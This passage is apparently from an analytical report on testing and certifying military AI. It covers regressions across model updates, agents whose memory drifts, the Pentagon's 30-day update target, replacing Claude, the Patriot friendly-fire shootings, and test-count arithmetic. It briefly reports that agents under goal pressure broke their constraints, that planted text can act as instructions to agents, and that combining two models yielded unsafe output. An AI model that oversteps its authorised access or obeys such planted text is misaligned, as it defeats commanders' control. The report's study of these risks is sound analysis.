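| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
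| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Knowledge | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Knowledge | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |

After every update, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, because Cacioli found that chance alone could have produced that many losses. Xu and Wu ran a similar check by shuffling the version labels a thousand times, and at least 95 percent of the shuffles produced no false changes.

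These rates probably overstate what would happen in easy cases. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, and on more than half of Cacioli's questions, both versions in a pair were always right or both were always wrong. A recogniser shown a tank in an open field in good light is unlikely to flip after an update. Flips should be more common in doubtful cases, where an officer would most want to know how the system behaves.

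How much some of the losses matter depends on who or what receives the answer. With the update to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored surface formatting. A staff officer would read past a misplaced heading, but a weapon-allocation program that requires input in a fixed format might reject the answer or misread it. The effect of an update also varies by subject. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics but better in economics, law and psychology, and Qwen 3 did worse in law, so a legal adviser and an engineer who tested the same update on their own work could reach opposite conclusions.

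Testers would save effort if they could tell in advance which cases were likely to flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict this in five updates of small open models. The new model's low confidence in its answer was the best signal on multiple-choice questions. It was less useful on hard mathematics and code, where comparing the old and new models' probabilities often helped more. No signal worked best throughout, so testers cannot safely re-examine only the cases where the new model has low confidence.

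Sheng and Lu report flip rates between 2.6 and 55.2 percent, depending on the update and the test. These rates cannot be compared directly with those in the table, because Sheng and Lu count flips as a share of the answers the old model got right and ran each question once. On MMLU-Pro, from which Cacioli also drew his questions, their rates of 24.7 to 29.3 percent come to 7 to 12 percent of all questions, close to his result. A ministry comparing flip rates from two suppliers needs to check that both divided by the same total.

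An update can change much of a model's behaviour while improving its average score only slightly. *MUSCLE*, an earlier study by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), found more negative flips in updates that brought smaller gains. Negative flip rates exceeded 60 percent in some cases, though in tests such as summarisation a slight drop in a continuous score could count as a flip. Sheng and Lu's extreme case fits this pattern, as the update with 55.2 percent flips raised the average mathematics score by only 1.8 points. Another update in their study gained 3.1 points with 2.6 percent flips, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much has changed.

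An update can also make a model more vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs without reducing its ordinary accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flips" for cases where the old model would still label an input correctly after a small, deliberate change, but the new model does not. Re-running the original test pictures would not reveal these losses, because the pictures do not contain such changes.

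### Change without a new version number

The updates described so far each had a date and a name. An agentic system with memory can also change while its version stays the same, because its memory is not part of the version and what it stores during one task affects what it does in the next.

Richard and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that maintains a picture of the shipping in an area and hands it from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its inferences along with its observations, without marking which is which. For example, it might infer on Monday that a vessel is a trawler because it moves slowly near fishing grounds. By the following Monday the entry may just read "trawler", and the agent may investigate other ships instead. Testers who started the agent with an empty memory would have seen it investigate that vessel.

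Nothing in this sequence triggers a new test. The software is the same and the configuration record is correct, but the test result no longer applies to the system that the officer of the watch is using. Two ships could also receive identical agents in January that behave differently by March because each has built up its own memory, even though both still have the same version number.

Freezing the memory would restore the tested condition, but the navy bought the agent to keep an up-to-date picture. If the memory were cleared periodically, the crew would lose any useful knowledge it contained. Richard and colleagues also note that existing re-testing practice starts from declared software releases and has no method for setting a new baseline when a system has changed in service. Methods for monitoring incoming data are more mature than methods for monitoring what agents do. The shipping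 example from Richard and colleagues is a constructed scenario, so it shows how the change can happen but not how large it would be in a fielded system.

### The 30-day target

The Department of War (2026) set a pace for declared updates in its AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026. The memorandum directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". It requires the ability to deploy new models within that time, but does not order every command to install every one. The intention to keep models current is clear enough, though, since the same paragraph says the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

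The memorandum does not specify how much of the 30 days is for testing. It mentions "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers, where testing could be either one of the blockers or one of the activities they hold up. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is one of the blockers. A new monthly board may waive any requirement that does not come from statute.

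Suppliers update models often enough for the target to matter. The five updates that Sheng and Lu studied came out between two and seven months after the versions they replaced. If a force had applied for security approval for Qwen 2 when it came out in June 2024, and approval had taken the full 18 months that Cameron Stanley said was possible, both Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 would have come out before the approval did. A force does not have to adopt every release, but Qwen 2 would already have been too old by the memorandum's standard when it was approved.

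The latest model is not always the safest. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark that put agents under pressure to reach a goal. Many leading models broke their constraints, and safety did not reliably improve from one generation to the next. For a military agent, breaking a constraint could mean querying a system it is not permitted to access.

The department's 30 days begin at public release, and the supplier may have run its own safety tests by then. Any such tests would be based on the supplier's idea of what an agent is authorised to do, which may differ from the limits a commander would set for an agent preparing target options.

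### Why keeping the old model does not solve the problem

A force could approve one version and refuse all updates. This would prevent negative flips, but the force would also miss the repairs. GPT-5.5 did reliably better than GPT-5.4 on nearly three times as many mathematics questions as it did worse on. If an update stopped a military system from labelling ambulances as trucks, a force that refused the update would knowingly keep that fault. However, some errors matter more than others, so newly recognising fifty supply trucks would not make up for newly misidentifying one school bus.

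Test results also go out of date when the model itself stays the same, because the world around it changes. Richard and colleagues note that changing environments and feedback loops can degrade a learned component after release even if nobody modifies it. Ukraine's drones already need continuous updates for this reason. A recogniser that scored 95 percent in January may still score 95 percent on the same pictures in June, but if hardly any vehicles at the front still look like those pictures, the score no longer shows how well the recogniser works there.

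The January memorandum makes the same case for speed when it calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". This is a strong reason to retrain a recogniser on last week's images from the front, but a weaker one to install the newest general-purpose language model within 30 days, because a commercial release may contain no information about the enemy's new camouflage. To justify installing new language models that quickly, the memorandum relies on its other argument, that frontier models are becoming smarter and more robust.

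A military force sometimes has no choice about changing models. Xu and Wu point out that suppliers retire commercial models on published schedules, and customers must then move to a successor or lose access.

### The order to replace Claude

In 2026 the Defense Department withdrew a model that its staff were using. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, had been the first AI model approved for the department's classified networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Anthropic wanted to explicitly bar its use for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes and argued that existing rules already prohibited those uses.

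The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, on March 3 according to Military Times or March 5 according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, said the reason was that the company's policy preferences were "baked into the model", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic sued, calling the designation unlawful retaliation, but lost its challenge in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

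A memo of March 6 gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products and contractors the same period to stop using them on defence work. CBS News reports that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The department's chief information officer would consider exemptions only for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative.

Removing the model also meant dealing with the prompts and workflows in Maven that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Prompts tuned for one model may work badly with the next, so a change of supplier can change the weights, training data, prompts and settings all at once. If the new system does worse on a task, testers have to work out which change was responsible. They can reuse their old test cases and pass marks, but they have to run the tests again.

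Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, who had helped the military adopt chatbots, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. One official said that in the meantime staff had gone back to doing some data queries by hand in Microsoft Excel. Several of these accounts come from anonymous staff and contractors who disliked the order and may have overstated the difficulty.

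Judging by the timetable, they seem to have overstated it somewhat. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a "fast-tracked migration" due to finish within weeks. The migration would then have taken about seven months, slightly longer than the memo allowed but far less than Saunders expected, so either certification was easier than he thought or the department did less of it.

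Vincent also reports that the department has begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. Tuning changes the weights, so test results for the public version describe a different version from the one in service. The flip rates Xu and Wu measured are a reason to test the tuned model separately, even if its name is almost the same.

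## How adversaries, connected systems and operators multiply the cases

Even if a force never updated its vehicle recogniser, it would still have to predict how the recogniser would behave in conditions nobody had tested. There are many such conditions because the surroundings vary in many respects at once, the enemy chooses some of the conditions, other systems supply the inputs and act on the outputs, and operators differ in what they know and how long they have to think.

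### Ten factors, a million combinations

Suppose ten factors affect whether the recogniser labels a vehicle correctly: terrain, season, time of day, weather, distance, camera angle, type of vehicle, its load, the dirt on it and whatever stands next to it. If each factor can take four values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. Testing one combination a minute, day and night, would take about two years. An eleventh factor with four values would make it eight years. Even four values can be too few. For weather, clear sky, rain, fog and snow leave out dust, which matters in a desert.

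Testers don't try every combination, because some cannot occur and test designs that cover every pair of values need far fewer runs. Testers also group cases they expect to turn out alike, but to do this they have to know which differences matter. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent recommends how to reassign military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another takes away the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester who sorted recommendations by type would group them together and might test only the harmless one.

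With agents, the order of events matters too. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of eight steps can take 390,625 paths through a single unchanging situation. An agent may also determine some of the conditions it operates under. Richard and colleagues' shipping agent, for example, decides which ships and aircraft to query for data. If testers make the weather worse and the agent responds by querying different sources, they cannot easily tell whether the weather or the change in sources caused a worse result.

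### An enemy who chooses the conditions

An operational profile describes how often each kind of condition occurs in actual use. If condition *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all cases, and the system is wrong in a share *eᵢ* of the cases in that condition, its overall error rate is

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ.

Testing can measure the error rates *e*. The shares *p* have to come from somewhere else, usually from past experience.

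Suppose a recogniser works in 100 equally common conditions. It is wrong 1 percent of the time in 99 of them and 50 percent of the time in the last. Its overall error rate is about 1.5 percent, which an official might accept. If the enemy discovers the weak condition and arranges for half its vehicles to appear in it, the overall error rate rises to 25.5 percent. The rise comes entirely from the change in how often each condition occurs, because the recogniser and its measured error rate in each condition stay the same.

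Past frequencies are a better guide for a self-driving car than for a military system, because an enemy may choose its actions to exploit the system's weaknesses, while the weather does not depend on the weaknesses of the car's cameras. To exploit a weakness, an enemy has to find it, be able to create the right conditions, and accept the drawbacks. For example, vehicles that move only when the recogniser works badly may arrive too late for the battle. But how far these requirements limit an enemy depends on its skill and resources, which tests on a range cannot measure.

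The problem is older than machine learning. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) recounts the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project for automatic defence against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that software to aim such weapons must rely on assumptions about the enemy's missiles, and that the enemy could change some of those missiles' characteristics on the day of battle. He also objected that nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. Military software normally became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but a nuclear missile attack would last only 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for such repairs.

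An adversary can also affect agents that search for their own information by writing text that the agents may read. Richard and colleagues point out that a language model can treat such text as an instruction, and that checking the text's format does not show that it is safe to read.

### Valid parts, invalid plan

Engineers usually test the parts of a system first and then the assembled system, where they concentrate on the connections. This saves work if each part behaves in the assembly as it did alone, and if engineers know how the parts affect one another, which they normally learn from a written specification. A radar, for example, sends a position and a speed in a fixed format. But two agents often communicate in ordinary text that one writes during the task and the other interprets, so testers have no complete specification to test against.

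Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which an orchestrator agent divides a campaign among three subagents, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each does its own part well, but they may assume different timelines and force positions. The supply plan might deliver fuel on Thursday to a brigade that the strike plan sends into action on Wednesday. A tester who examined either plan alone would find nothing wrong.

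Suppose there are three equally plausible timelines, and each of three subagents picks one at random without telling the others. All three will pick the same timeline only one time in nine, so eight out of nine combined plans would contain a contradiction even if every subagent scored 100 percent in its own tests. This is an extreme case, because real subagents would share some information. A simple remedy is to give them all the same timeline, but someone has to realise beforehand that they need to share it.

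Human staffs also produce plans that don't fit together, but the supply officer and the strike planner talk to each other, and one of them may notice that the dates in their plans differ. Richard and colleagues observe that handing the coordination to an orchestrator also removes the checking that took place in those conversations.

Mistakes can also become more convincing as agents pass them on. One agent might report a "possible launcher", the next might summarise this as "launcher", and an agent comparing the two might treat them as independent confirmation. Whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself, according to research that Richard and colleagues cite. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes four ways to connect agents. They can work independently, report to an orchestrator, exchange information as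 equals, or combine the last two arrangements. Independent agents cannot pass errors to one another or correct one another's mistakes.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models, attacked separately, each complied with less than 3 percent of a malicious user's requests. By using them together, the user got unsafe output 43 percent of the time. The user was deliberately looking for such a combination, so the figure is weak evidence of how often one would arise by accident in a command system.

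### How much do connections matter?

Richard and colleagues doubt that tests of the whole assembly are precise enough to solve this problem. They write that the reported effects of seven out of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. This claim goes further than their source, because Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured the variation for only one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on one set of customer-service tasks.

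Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared an agent working without coordination with two arrangements for sharing records of earlier failures. On the first attempt at each task there were no records to share, so sharing could not affect the score. Yet on those attempts, one sharing arrangement scored 18 percentage points better than the other over 100 tasks, a statistically significant difference. When they repeated the experiment, the same arrangement scored 3 points worse. For the comparison they considered cleanest, the two experiments together were compatible with any difference from −2 to +12 points.

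They then compared ten published improvements with this range, and seven were smaller than 12 points. The ten results came from eight papers, which used other models, other tasks and sometimes other measures, such as a text's similarity to a reference answer. Nobody had measured the variation in those experiments in the same way. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison "illustrative rather than systematic". In their own smaller trials, the differences almost vanished on airline tasks and reached 20 points with a larger model. The 12-point threshold therefore does not apply even to closely related tests, and the seven improvements may be real.

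Their calculation of how many tasks a tester needs is more useful. Detecting a 10-point improvement from a starting success rate of 50 percent would take 388 tasks for each arrangement, or 249 if both attempted the same tasks. A 5-point improvement would take 1,565, or 1,003 with the same tasks. The public customer-service test has 114. An army would probably want to know about a 5-point loss, but it would have trouble staging the thousand or so realistic planning exercises needed to detect one.

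There is better evidence that coordination causes some failures. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy cite a study that attributed about 37 percent of failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs to breakdowns between agents. Those failures were visible in the records, so they did not have to be inferred from a small difference in average scores.

### Operators who have to step in

A person who supervises a system needs an accurate idea of what it is doing, the authority to stop it and enough time to act. A rested specialist may catch a wrong label that a new arrival watching six screens would miss, and missing it can be fatal. Adding the operator's experience and workload to the ten factors above, with four values each, raises the number of combinations to almost 17 million.

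Automation bias means relying on an automatic system more than its performance justifies. It arises partly because operators who see a system succeed all day stop watching it closely. Richard and colleagues summarise decades of research in which more automation improved routine work and often reduced the operator's workload, but also made people slower to notice a failure and worse at taking over. Showing operators the system's reasons does not always help, because a plausible explanation can increase their trust in a wrong answer.

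Time pressure makes this worse. Suppose an agent produces a recommendation every 20 seconds, and an officer needs two minutes to check one properly. The officer can check one in six and must approve, reject or ignore the rest without a proper check. In Richard and colleagues' scenario, the agent produces the most recommendations when the fighting is most intense, which is also when the officer has the least time for each. A high approval rate could then mean either that the recommendations are very good or that the officer has stopped reading them.

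After an update, operators can suddenly be wrong about where a system fails, as those who had learned to distrust the old recogniser at dusk would be. Their understanding can also go out of date over years when a force changes what it uses a system for, as happened to the American crews who took Patriot missiles to Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its computers track and classify flying objects, and operators at a control station see the results as icons on a screen. As MIT Technology Review explains, the system also exchanges coded signals with aircraft to check whether they are friendly, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF).

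On March 23, 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the pilot and navigator died and that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, in which nobody died, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

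Patriot did very well at its intended task. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

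With numbers like these, even a rare mistake matters. The two shootings come to about one for every 20,000 flights, but American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, so 18 percent of their engagements were against their own side. In a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, a far smaller share of engagements would have been wrong with the same classification logic.

#### Classification and missing links

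The British inquiry found that the immediate cause of the Tornado's loss was its misidentification, which the battery acted on under its self-defence rules. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists the inquiry's other contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for engaging them and the firing doctrine. Engineers had set the classification criteria, so the system gave the crew a wrong answer without needing a learned component.

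The Defense Science Board also found that the IFF system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it already had in many training exercises. Data from other radars, on aircraft and ships covering the same airspace, might have made up for this. But the communication links and the means of matching one radar's tracks with another's did not exist, although people tended to assume that all these systems routinely shared data. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its connection to its own battalion headquarters was weak.

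#### Crews trained to trust the system

The Army had set up Patriot to operate largely automatically and trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would call for such a design, but considered it poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

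Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked for a study of how the Army had got into this position. John Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, carried it out. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing systems around the people who use them, and in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traced the problem back to well before the war.

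Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft. Engineers automated more of it as threats became more complex, and the crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it. Designers paid little attention to which tasks this left for people, or whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct this fault, and the Army did not cover the fault in operator training or combat procedures. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system.

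Training consisted mainly of rote drills, and the Army measured crews by how well they performed them. Crews who did well therefore seemed ready for combat, but the drills had not taught them to question a classification. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in important posts at the control stations. Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who in one sense did what the Army had trained them to do.

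The inquiries did not sort the causes by mechanism, and some causes fit more than one, but a rough division is possible:

| Mechanism | What contributed to the shootings |
|---|---|
| Environment | Thousands of friendly flights for every missile; classification criteria that a friendly aircraft could meet |
| Adversary | Preparation for heavy missile attacks that did not come |
| Connected systems | Poor IFF performance; weak or missing links to other radars and headquarters |
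| Operators | Rote training, inexperience, trust in the software, and test findings that never reached the crews |

The adversary's part was indirect, since nothing in these accounts suggests that Iraq deceived the system. The other causes mattered in combination, because the crew might have realised that the classification was wrong if the Tornado's equipment had responded correctly or if another radar station had told the battery that an aircraft was coming home. This is only a likely reconstruction, since the Defense Science Board's full report is classified and, according to its public summary, there was often too little data to establish exactly what failed.

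The Board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. Hawley quotes its further advice to train crews on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Safe corridors reduce the number of cases a crew has to judge, whatever software it uses. Giving operators more control is harder to combine with speed, because the heavy attack that justified automatic operation could still happen, and a crew would not then have time to question every classification.

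### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents like these are unavoidable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts interact in ways neither designers nor operators can foresee. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to interrupt a failure. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, not because they happen often. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the others.

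Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies the theory to weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. He considers both the probability of a failure and the damage it could do, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long it takes before a person can correct the failure. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each task and waits for approval, a supervised one carries on unless someone intervenes, and a fully autonomous one gives nobody the chance to intervene in time. In the worst case Scharre describes, a fully autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type do the same because they share the fault.

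He also writes that failures in complex systems become inevitable over a long enough time. This is true if the chance of failure stays constant. For example, if each of 41,000 flights had an independent chance of one in 100,000 of being shot down by its own side, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 34 percent. But the same reasoning applies to any activity with some risk, including driving to work, so inevitability alone is a poor argument against a weapon. It is better to base a decision on how often the weapon fails and how much damage it does before someone stops it.

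Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, gave the best-known reply to Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which ran complex, tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and looked for what they had in common. People in them checked one another's work, trained constantly and studied small mistakes before they became large ones. Authority moved to whoever could see the problem, so even a junior sailor could halt landings on a carrier.

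The political scientist Scott Sagan examined near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that an organisation with a superb safety record had sometimes been lucky. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better than the opposing theory did.

The Patriot case does not settle the dispute. Researchers on high reliability could point out that the Army had done almost the opposite of what they recommend, because it neither told crews about known faults nor taught them to question the system. Perrow's supporters could reply that investigators can nearly always find such shortcomings after an accident, and that organisations under pressure regularly develop them. If the Berkeley researchers are right, better training and reporting can make a complex weapon acceptably safe, but if Perrow is right, a force should also simplify the weapon,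 slow it down or restrict its use.

Perrow's remedies look safer to rely on for systems with learned components. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, and sailors can stop the operation. A unit whose recogniser is updated frequently has less time to learn how each version fails, and nobody is in a position to stop a fully autonomous weapon. Better training would still help, as it would have helped the Patriot crews.

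### Why some military automation works

Lindsay explains more generally why AI should do less well in war than in business. In his account, machine learning automates prediction, which economists define as filling in missing information, such as the label of an image. A decision also requires data and a judgment of which outcomes are better. As prediction becomes easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable.

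Businesses get good data and agreed aims from stable institutions. A ride-hailing company has standard maps, records of millions of earlier trips, contracts that courts will enforce, and passengers who agree on what a successful trip is. Wars, by contrast, are rare and differ from one another, so data from one may not suit the next. Allies, services and politicians disagree about aims. The enemy also has an incentive to corrupt the data and to fight in places and ways that the system's training did not cover.

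Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed as ones in which machine learning tends to work. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback, and a task that does not change quickly or need long chains of reasoning. He finds that only one, a tolerance for error, is easier to meet in war, and not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues. He still expects military AI to succeed at tasks that institutions have made regular, above all in logistics, administration and some intelligence work.

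Missile defence supports Lindsay's argument. Iron Dome reportedly works well at a task with clear inputs, quick feedback and an aim that hardly anyone on the defending side disputes. Patriot is an even better test, because in a single month of 2003 it succeeded at one task and failed at another. Hitting a ballistic missile depends mainly on physics, while recognising a friendly aircraft depends on working codes, agreed routes and shared radar data, which are institutions in Lindsay's sense. The institutions that failed were the coalition's own, so an army can lack the ones it needs even without enemy interference.

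Ukraine's drones are harder for Lindsay's theory to explain. They operate at the front, where the enemy keeps changing how it hides, yet AI reportedly makes them hit far more often. Lindsay could answer that guiding a drone over the last stretch to its target is a narrow task, and that the recognition models keep working only because people continually retrain them on new images. That would fit his prediction that more AI will make armed forces depend more on people. But if any task can be called regular enough after AI succeeds at it, no result could contradict the theory.

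A fairer test would score each task against the eight conditions before anyone fields the system. The condition about long chains of reasoning needs revising, because agents now work through many steps. The planning example shows, however, that they can still produce plans that contradict one another. On the remaining conditions, intercepting a missile scores well, while recognising vehicles scores well only until the enemy changes how the vehicles look. Campaign planning, which the Defense Department included in the original scope of Agent Network, meets hardly any of them.

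## How uncertainty about the design and about operations combine

A system's overall error rate depends on how common each condition is and how often the system is wrong in it. When a force keeps replacing versions, each version *v* has its own error rates, so with *k* conditions the formula becomes

E(v) = p₁e₁(v) + p₂e₂(v) + … + pₖeₖ(v),

where *pᵢ* is, as before, the share of cases in condition *i*, and *eᵢ(v)* is version *v*'s error rate in it. Operational complexity makes the shares uncertain, because nobody knows before a battle how much of it will take place in smoke or dust. Design uncertainty makes the error rates uncertain, because engineers can only learn them by running the model, and every update replaces them with new ones.

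Researchers on self-driving cars use the same reasoning. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) describe the setting a car drives in by how often each kind of traffic scenario occurs. A list of possible scenarios would not be enough, because a car can fail at different rates in two cities that have the same kinds of weather and traffic in different proportions.

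The formula multiplies the two factors, so how much uncertainty about one matters depends on the other. If a version is wrong equally often in every condition, the mix of conditions makes no difference. Similarly, a high error rate in fog is harmless in a campaign without fog. The danger comes from conditions that may turn out to be common and where the system is often wrong.

### Two versions in smoke

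The following numbers are invented. Two versions of the vehicle recogniser were tested on a set of images, 97 percent of them clear and 3 percent smoky. In the battle where the army then uses the recogniser, 40 percent of the images are smoky.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on clear images | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Errors on smoky images | 8% | 12% |
| Overall errors with 3% smoke (test set) | 0.725% | 0.651% |
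| Overall errors with 40% smoke (in use) | 3.5% | 4.98% |

Version B's overall error rate is 0.97 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 12 = 0.651 percent in the test and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 12 = 4.98 percent in use. B has the lower overall error rate only when fewer than about 4.8 percent of images are smoky. A ministry that chooses B for its test score is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that smoke will stay rare.

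Suppose the army tested version A, then installed version B and fought in smoke. Replacing A with B on the old test set lowers the error rate by 0.07 percentage points. Keeping A but moving to the smoky battle raises it by 2.78 points. Together, these effects predict a rise of 2.70 points, but the actual rise is 4.26 because B is weakest in the condition that became common. Testing B under the old conditions and A under the new ones could miss this extra rise even if both tests were done correctly, so someone has to test B in smoke.

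An ordinary test set has too few smoky images to distinguish A from B reliably. If 3 percent of its 1,000 images are smoky, A would make 2.4 errors on those 30 images on average, and B would make 3.6. Telling an 8 percent error rate from a 12 percent one takes roughly 900 smoky images for each version, by the usual standard of 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With the same share of smoky images, the test set would need about 30,000 images.

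It is cheaper to collect smoky images deliberately and report the error rate for each condition. A commander who expects heavy smoke can then account for it in the formula, which is impossible if the test report gives only the overall score.

### Counting trials without a failure

How many trials does it take to measure one of these error rates? The simplest case is a run of trials without any failure. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the number of trials at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

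n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

The number of trials, rounded up, is 299 for a failure rate of 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Three divided by the failure rate is a useful approximation.

Here, "95 percent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passes is 95 percent likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these are radically different ideas, although people base decisions on both.

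If testers knew the mix of conditions in advance, they could draw 299 trials from that mix and make a claim about the overall failure rate. When they don't know it, they can test each condition separately. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in each condition, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. If the failure rate is below 1 percent in each of twenty conditions, it is therefore below 1 percent in any mix of them, including one chosen by an enemy. Running 299 trials in each of the twenty conditions takes 5,980 trials, which is 5,681 more than testers would need if they knew the mix, and the result still doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought of.

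Each new version has new error rates, so testing twelve versions in a year would take 71,760 trials. This is manageable for a recogniser, because a computer can run stored pictures quickly and people need to label only 5,980 of them, which testers can reuse for every version as long as no developer trains on them. The same number of trials would take almost 200 years for a planning agent that can only be judged in a one-day exercise with a human staff, so testers run most of their trials in simulation.

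Even these totals are too low for a realistic programme, because good systems sometimes fail. Suppose a version's true failure rate is 0.1 percent in every condition, a tenth of the permitted rate. Its chance of completing all 5,980 trials without a failure is about one in 400. Testers can allow one failure in each condition if they raise the number of trials per condition from 299 to 473, but the version's chance of passing in all twenty conditions would still be less than one in five. Testers need many more trials to set a standard that good versions usually pass and bad ones rarely do.

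### What the trial count assumes

Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the system tested, the test conditions, the points sampled and the measures each match its use. For the arithmetic above, the trials must therefore be independent, the sample representative, the version fixed and the verdict on each trial reliable.

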